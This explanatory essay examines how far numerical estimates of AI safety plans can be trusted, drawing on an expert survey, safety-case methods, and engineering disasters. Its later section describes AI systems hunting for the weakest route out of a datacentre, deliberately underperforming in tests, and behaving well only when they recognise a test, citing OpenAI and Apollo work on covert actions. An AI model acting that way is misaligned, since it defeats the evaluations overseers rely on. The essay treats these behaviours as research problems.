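The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey on a similar question. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them responded. They chose the categories they knew about from a list of 20, which contained 105 areas in all, and rated each area from 1 to 5 by how strongly they agreed with two statements:

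- *Importance*: solving the area's main challenges and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic impact.
- *Tractability*: an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. These are some of the results:

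| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
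| 6 | Detecting and addressing hidden capabilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 4 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 10 |
| 34 | Datacentre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.20 | 7 |
| 44 | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |

Nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. Debate has a slightly higher importance rating than control mechanisms but ranks well below them, because respondents thought $10 million would achieve less there. The area on hidden capabilities includes models that deliberately underperform in tests, a problem closely related to exploration hacking. This area received the most ratings of any, and they varied very little. Opinions on datacentre security varied much more.

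O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending smaller sums on independent tests of dangerous capabilities, oversight tools and testbeds for groups of interacting AI agents. They recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for security problems such as protecting AI supply chains, which respondents considered important but hard to solve with $10 million.

The ranking is only a rough guide. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered 3 instead of 5, the area would have fallen to sixth. Most of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues invited had written papers in the areas on the list, and respondents rated areas they worked in or knew well. Because the survey was anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favoured their own field. The published top 15 also includes two areas with average tractability ratings below 4, the list's stated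 cut-off.

The survey's importance statement resembles improvement potential, since respondents are asked to imagine a complete solution. But the ratings are a poor measure of how much that solution would reduce risk, which an importance calculation needs. A rating of 5 means strong agreement that the reduction would be significant, and someone could give that rating to either a 10% reduction or a 90% one.

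A tractability rating also doesn't measure how much confidence in a link would rise. Testing methods can make measurable progress within two years, for instance by detecting more hidden capabilities, while a proof about debate might yield no measurable progress until it is finished. The wording may therefore favour evaluation over theory.

Multiplying the ratings creates another problem, because the resulting ranking depends on where the scale starts. If the scale ran from 0 to 4, evaluation methodology, now 14th, would rank above research on how language models reason, now 12th, even with the same underlying judgments.

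Respondents also rated each area separately, without a particular plan in mind, so we can't tell from their answers whether two gaps need filling together or whether a new layer would fail along with an old one. To find out, researchers could show experts a specific plan and ask how much a fixed grant would raise confidence in each link, then ask again, assuming a related gap had already been filled.

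### Which doubts to investigate first

Barrett and colleagues propose a way to rank defeaters, or doubts about a safety case. It has three steps:

1. Start with doubts about the logic of the argument.
2. Next, investigate doubts that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they were upheld. Later changes of this kind could make earlier work useless.
3. Give each remaining doubt a score, and investigate those with the highest scores first.

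The score is

(chance that the doubt is upheld + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort

with each of the three quantities between 0 and 1. A team can also give each quantity a weight, so that a team with few staff might put more weight on effort.

Barrett and colleagues tried this on two doubts about their claim of detection and shutdown within seven days. The first was that monitoring might be too slow, since attackers have gone undetected for weeks in the past. The second was that commercial pressure might stop managers from following the shutdown protocol. Barrett and colleagues assumed these values:

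| Doubt | Chance it is upheld | Confidence in the seven-day claim if refuted | Gain | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring is too slow | 0.75 | 0.25, up from 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers delay the shutdown | 0.65 | 0.20, up from 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The doubt about monitoring ranks first, but the gains in confidence hardly affect the scores because they are so small compared with the other numbers. Without them, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. A doubt with a 0.9 chance of being upheld and an effort of 0.6 would score 1.5 even if refuting it added nothing to confidence in the claim. Barrett and colleagues recognise the difference in scale and recommend testing how the choice of weights changes the ranking.

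Adding the chance and the gain also mixes two aims. A team that wants to raise confidence should multiply the gain by the chance of refuting the doubt, then divide by effort. Monitoring still ranks above the shutdown, with 0.033 against 0.013, but in general this method lowers the rank of doubts that will probably be upheld.

A team that wants to find a fatal flaw quickly should divide the chance that each doubt is upheld by the effort of investigating it, and start with the highest ratio. This order gives the lowest expected effort if the doubts are independent and any one of them would be enough to reject the claim. Starting with monitoring takes 0.6 units of effort, plus 0.8 to investigate the shutdown in the quarter of cases where the monitoring doubt is refuted, for an average of 0.80. Starting with the shutdown takes 1.01 on average.

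The method assumes that doubts are independent. Barrett and colleagues note that in practice one test might provide evidence about two doubts, or one change to the system might make another doubt irrelevant. Either possibility is a reason to give an investigation higher priority.

### When finding out is worth more than strengthening

A test that shows whether L2 holds can be more valuable than research that makes the agent more honest, if the result would change what the developer decides to do.

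Suppose a successful deployment is worth 1 and holding the system back is worth 0. The illustrative plan has a 0.302 chance of success, so deploying is worthwhile only if the loss from a failed deployment would be less than about 0.43. Suppose researchers can either raise L2 by 0.1 or find out for certain whether it holds. If it holds, the plan's chance of success rises to 0.504. If it doesn't, the plan will fail, and the developer can hold the system back.

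| Cost of a failed deployment | Decision without more research | Value of raising L2 by 0.1 | Value of finding out whether L2 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Deploy | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 | Deploy | 0.071 | 0.160 |
| 0.8 | Hold back | 0 | 0.064 |
| 2 | Hold back | 0 | 0 |

When failure would do little harm, strengthening the link is better than testing, because the developer would deploy anyway and the test prevents only a small loss. Avoiding a bad deployment becomes more valuable as the harm from failure grows. When that harm is set at 0.8, a favourable test result justifies deployment but the stronger link alone does not.

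If success gains 1 and failure loses 2, even learning that L2 holds would not justify deployment, so testing L2 alone has no value. Tests, like improvements, can be worth more together. If researchers tested both L2 and L3, they would have a 42% chance of finding that both hold. The plan would then have a 72% chance of success, enough to justify deployment, so the two tests together would be worth 0.067. An AI catastrophe could lose far more than 2 on this scale, in which case developers would need strong evidence about every link.

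The test also has to be accurate. Suppose it always passes an honest agent but sometimes passes a dishonest one. At a cost of 0.8, it must catch about 80% of the cases where L2 fails, or a pass will not justify deployment and the test will be worthless. A deceptive agent might well beat a test that works on today's models.

Testing also doesn't help if the developer would ignore the result. A company that intends to deploy regardless gains nothing from learning that L2 has failed, but a stronger L2 would still make its deployment safer. The survey's high ratings for evaluation therefore make most sense if test results affect decisions, for example because a regulator or an internal safety board can stop a release.

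Testing can also save research money. If L2 has a 40% chance of failing and nobody could repair it, there is a 40% chance that money spent on L1 would not help this plan. Testing L2 first would be worthwhile if the test cost less than 40% of the L1 project and the delay did no harm. The case for testing first is weaker if the work on L1 would also help another plan, as Pfau expects of most research problems in the debate sketch.

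## How far can such an estimate be trusted?

Nobody has used AI safety plans often enough to compare their predicted chance of success with their actual success rate. Engineers have more data for making this comparison for spacecraft and nuclear reactors, which also depend on many parts and backups.

### Predicted and actual failures in engineering

NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman recorded both figures in his appendix to the official report on the 1986 loss of Challenger. NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

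The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about one in a million if the managers' figure had been right, and 39% if the engineers' figure had been. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since they are consistent with rates from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19, but they rule out the managers' figure.

The managers had used optimistic inputs. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets' joints, in one case by a third of the ring's radius. NASA described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong. Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but cold weather stiffened both rings. Columbia broke up because insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. NASA had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem.

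*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses the Challenger disaster as a warning about relying on numerical risk estimates. The engineers had serious concerns about the O-rings in cold weather but had not quantified them, and the managers relied on risk figures that understated the uncertainty.

The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011, power reactors around the world had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, so the expected number of core melts at that rate was about 0.7. Three major accidents had occurred: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. At the predicted rate, the chance of three or more accidents was about 4%. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl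 was a Soviet design.

At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Early risk analyses paid more attention to operators failing to act than to their doing the wrong thing. Fukushima's owners had prepared for a tsunami of less than 6 metres, but one about 14 metres high knocked out most of the emergency generators and the electrical switchgear together, just as a flooded basement would disable both of the hospital's backups.

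Leaving out a cause of failure always makes a system look safer than it is, and so does treating backups as independent when they share a weakness. Both errors would make an AI safety plan's chance of success look too high, so they don't cancel out as more parts go into the calculation. Assuming independence between parts that must all work usually makes the estimate too low, so a forecaster has to check that assumption separately from the one about backups.

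### When the calculation itself may be wrong

The chance of an error in the calculation limits how small a risk figure anyone should believe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only the risk if its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

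P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

The effect is especially large for a plan with many layers. If ten independent layers each fail one time in ten, they all fail one time in ten billion. But suppose there is a 1% chance that this model is wrong, perhaps because the layers share a cause of failure, and that the plan would then have a 10% chance of failing. The overall chance of failure is about one in a thousand. An eleventh such layer would divide the one-in-ten-billion figure by ten but barely change the overall chance of failure.

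Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody notices. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though an arithmetical slip can kill.

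Ord and colleagues' test case is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, but they also examine the safety report for RHIC, an older particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared that RHIC might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. The analysis behind the report put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk.

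The argument did have a flaw. It relied on natural particle collisions not having destroyed planets and stars, but observers could exist only where their own planet had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected limit on the risk was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden a danger, but the safety argument had been unsound throughout those five years.

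A second argument makes an estimate more reliable if it does not depend on the first. A 2008 study by Giddings and Mangano of whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes used three arguments. The first was that any black holes would evaporate, and the other two covered the possibility that they would not. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even three good arguments can't justify a figure that small, because the chance that all three are wrong is far larger.

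The correction is less dramatic for moderate probabilities. In the illustrative plan, suppose there is a 20% chance that a necessary link is missing from the list and that the plan would then succeed only 5% of the time. Its chance of success falls from 0.302 to

0.8 × 0.302 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.252

The same doubt would matter much more for a plan with a calculated 0.999 chance of success, lowering that chance to 0.809 and raising the chance of failure from 0.1% to 19%. The higher a plan's calculated chance of success, the more its real chance depends on whether the calculation is right.

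Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their argument could be flawed, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million. A more practical difficulty is estimating the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest number to estimate, and the 5% in the illustrative plan has no better basis than the link confidences.

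### Tests of the methods

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested the formulas that turn confidence in evidence into confidence in a conclusion. Of the twelve proposed methods they found, five used Bayesian networks (diagrams of conditional probabilities), six used theories that, like subjective logic, separate disbelief from uncertainty, and one used a weighted average.

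For each method, Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce the proposers' worked example. When they altered an example to look for an implausible result, they kept its rules and weights where possible, which made it harder for a proposer to claim that they had misused the method.

They reproduced the examples for ten methods and found counterexamples to nine. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in 2020 that all twelve could give implausible results, which overstates the finding. Still, the lack of a counterexample is only weak evidence in a method's favor. Guiochet and colleagues' formula, with its odd cap on confidence, is one of the three methods without one.

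Like Diemert and Weber's averaging rule, a weighted average can hide a fatal gap. If a safety argument covers ten equally weighted hazards, and the developers have fully dealt with nine and ignored the tenth, the average is 0.9, even if the tenth could destroy the system.

Graydon and Holloway object more broadly that hardly anybody had checked whether the methods work. They list an empirical assessment for only two of the twelve. Most proposers had offered a single example with a plausible answer, which cannot show that a method is right in other cases. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone uses such figures to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

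In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product rule or the sum of doubts for general use. Both rules give very low confidence in the top claim, almost regardless of the argument's shape. Their new method takes account of why a step has several sub-claims. For example, if testing and automated code analysis both support the claim that a program is correct, the second check should raise confidence, but the product rule would lower it.

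This criticism applies to a forecaster who splits the support for one claim into overlapping pieces and multiplies their probabilities as if every piece were necessary, but not to the chain rule when every link is necessary, as in the debate plan.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. That removes a known objection but isn't evidence that the method is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby still want reviewers to judge a case mainly by its logic and by how well it withstands challenges. According to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides from Rushby's institute, SRI International, assessors should use calculated doubt to keep track of the weak parts of an argument and to compare arguments, but not to make overall decisions.

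*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 critique of safety cases for advanced AI, finds that most of them are qualitative and doubts that many of the quantitative methods from older industries will transfer. For example, engineers already find it hard to prove mathematically that ordinary software is correct, and a large neural network is much more complex. The critique also objects to safety cases that developers write only once a system exists. A safety case that relies mainly on a finished model behaving well in tests has little other support if the tests are misleading.

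### Systems that look for gaps and recognise tests

A machine's failure rate usually describes how often it breaks by accident. A capable AI system might instead look for the weakest part of the protections around it. Suppose there are ten ways out of a datacentre, and each has an independent 1% chance of being open. A system that tries one at random gets out 1% of the time, but one that can find any open route gets out 9.6% of the time. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that in security an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while the defender has to protect against all of them.

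An AI system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported a method that trains a model to reason about written rules against covert behaviour before it acts. In tests, the method reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats this result as an implicit argument that the method reduces risk.

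However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. OpenAI and Apollo found that models took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of this, and could not rule out that test recognition explained part of the improvement. Researchers detected test recognition by reading the models' reasoning. The reasoning of OpenAI's newest model is harder to monitor, so a low rate of visible test recognition would be less reassuring there.

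The estimate for a link can depend heavily on whether a dishonest agent can recognise a test. Suppose, for illustration, that confidence in an agent's honesty is 0.6 before the test, and that an honest agent passes 99% of the time and a dishonest one 20% of the time. A pass then raises confidence to 0.88. If a dishonest agent can recognise the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass raises confidence only to 0.61. Repeating the test would add little, because an agent that recognised the first version would probably recognise the next one too.

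A model that can tell when it is being tested, and behaves well only then, can bias the evidence for every link at once. Developers may use its behaviour in tests to judge whether it has explored its strategies fully in debate training, whether its answers are honest, whether it stays honest, and how many harmful actions it would need to do damage.

The illustrative confidences may be right only if behaviour in tests is representative. If there is a 30% chance that it is not, and each link would then be only half as likely to hold, the plan's chance of success falls from 0.302 to 0.217. The effect on layers can be much worse. If two layers each fail 1% of the time in tests and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 cases. If there is also a 10% chance that the tests are misleading and each layer really fails half the time, they fail together in about 2.5% of cases,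 or 250 times as often.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the same problem for an overall safety assessment, which in their plan is an estimate of the probability that the next AI agent is not scheming. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they have to combine indirect evidence, such as the results of honesty tests. Their uncertainties about these results are correlated, and the research may contain undetected systematic errors. In most fields, later work corrects such errors, but here the first clear sign of one could be the failure the assessment was meant to prevent.

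### What ranges and comparisons can still do

Verbal estimates have these problems too. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted an official assessment of a "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Numerical estimates are also easier to prove wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a forecast that AI will increase damage tenfold. If losses stay the same, the forecasters can look for their mistake, whereas a forecast of "significant" damage is much harder to refute.

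The same research group at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, used this method to build nine models of cyberattacks, from phishing emails to state espionage, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, all of which the attacker has to complete.

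Experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI systems able to solve particular test problems. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. A computer then repeatedly drew values from these ranges to produce a range for the total damage. Each draw took all its values from one expert, so the simulation could reflect an expert's optimism about several factors at once.

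Nine human experts did this for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used five simulated experts, all versions of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ransomware model, the two groups' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

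Murray and colleagues therefore advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the models can help defenders decide which risks to address first. That is reasonable when the same error affects everything being compared. For example, if the simulated experts underestimated damage by the same factor in every model, the models' ranking would not change.

The errors were less uniform in two of the nine models, where present AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts thought the tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a technical cause. Some of the original ranges without AI were lopsided, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowered the average. A difference between two scenarios can therefore come from how someone drew the ranges.

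Ranges also rely on experts knowing how uncertain they are. Murray and colleagues checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Like the engineering estimates, the models leave out possible causes, including defenders who respond with AI of their own, AI developers' safeguards against misuse, and entirely new kinds of attack.

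Here are illustrative ranges for the debate plan, centred on the confidences used so far.

| Link | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: training makes good debaters | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| L2: good debaters are mostly honest | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| L3: the honesty lasts | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| L4: the setting tolerates errors | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The estimate for the plan would reach either extreme only if all four links were at the same end of their ranges. If every value in a range is equally likely and the errors in the four estimates are independent, the middle two-thirds of results lie between about 0.22 and 0.38. If the same optimism or pessimism affects all four estimates equally, the middle two-thirds lie between 0.16 and 0.51. A forecaster who draws each link's value separately would therefore report too narrow a range if one bias, such as test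 recognition, affects all four.

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time to see how much that input affects the answer. Moving L2 from 0.4 to 0.8, with the other links at their central values, raises the plan's chance of success from 0.20 to 0.40. Moving L1 across its whole range raises it only from 0.27 to 0.34. Better evidence about L2 would therefore narrow the estimate more than better evidence about L1, even though nobody knows whether the central estimate of 0.302 is right.

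Some comparisons depend on very few of the inputs. The independent backup for L2 raises that link from 0.6 to 0.8, which improves the plan's chance of success by a third. The correlated backup raises it to 0.68, an improvement of 13%. As long as the backups don't affect L1, L3 and L4, these percentages don't depend on the confidences in those links, so the independent backup is better even if those confidences are badly wrong.

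Comparing two different plans is riskier, because an error can affect only one of them. Suppose a second plan relies on physical security rather than on how the model behaves in tests, and has an illustrative chance of success of 0.28. The debate plan looks slightly better, at 0.302. But if there is a 20% chance that the tests are misleading, and the debate plan would succeed only 2% of the time in that case, its chance of success falls to 0.246, which makes the second plan the better choice.

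Even a reliable comparison cannot show that the better plan is safe enough to use. As Murray and colleagues note in their methodology paper, US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to less than one per billion flight hours. To set a similar limit for AI, a regulator would need an absolute figure, and nobody has shown that the available methods can produce an accurate one.
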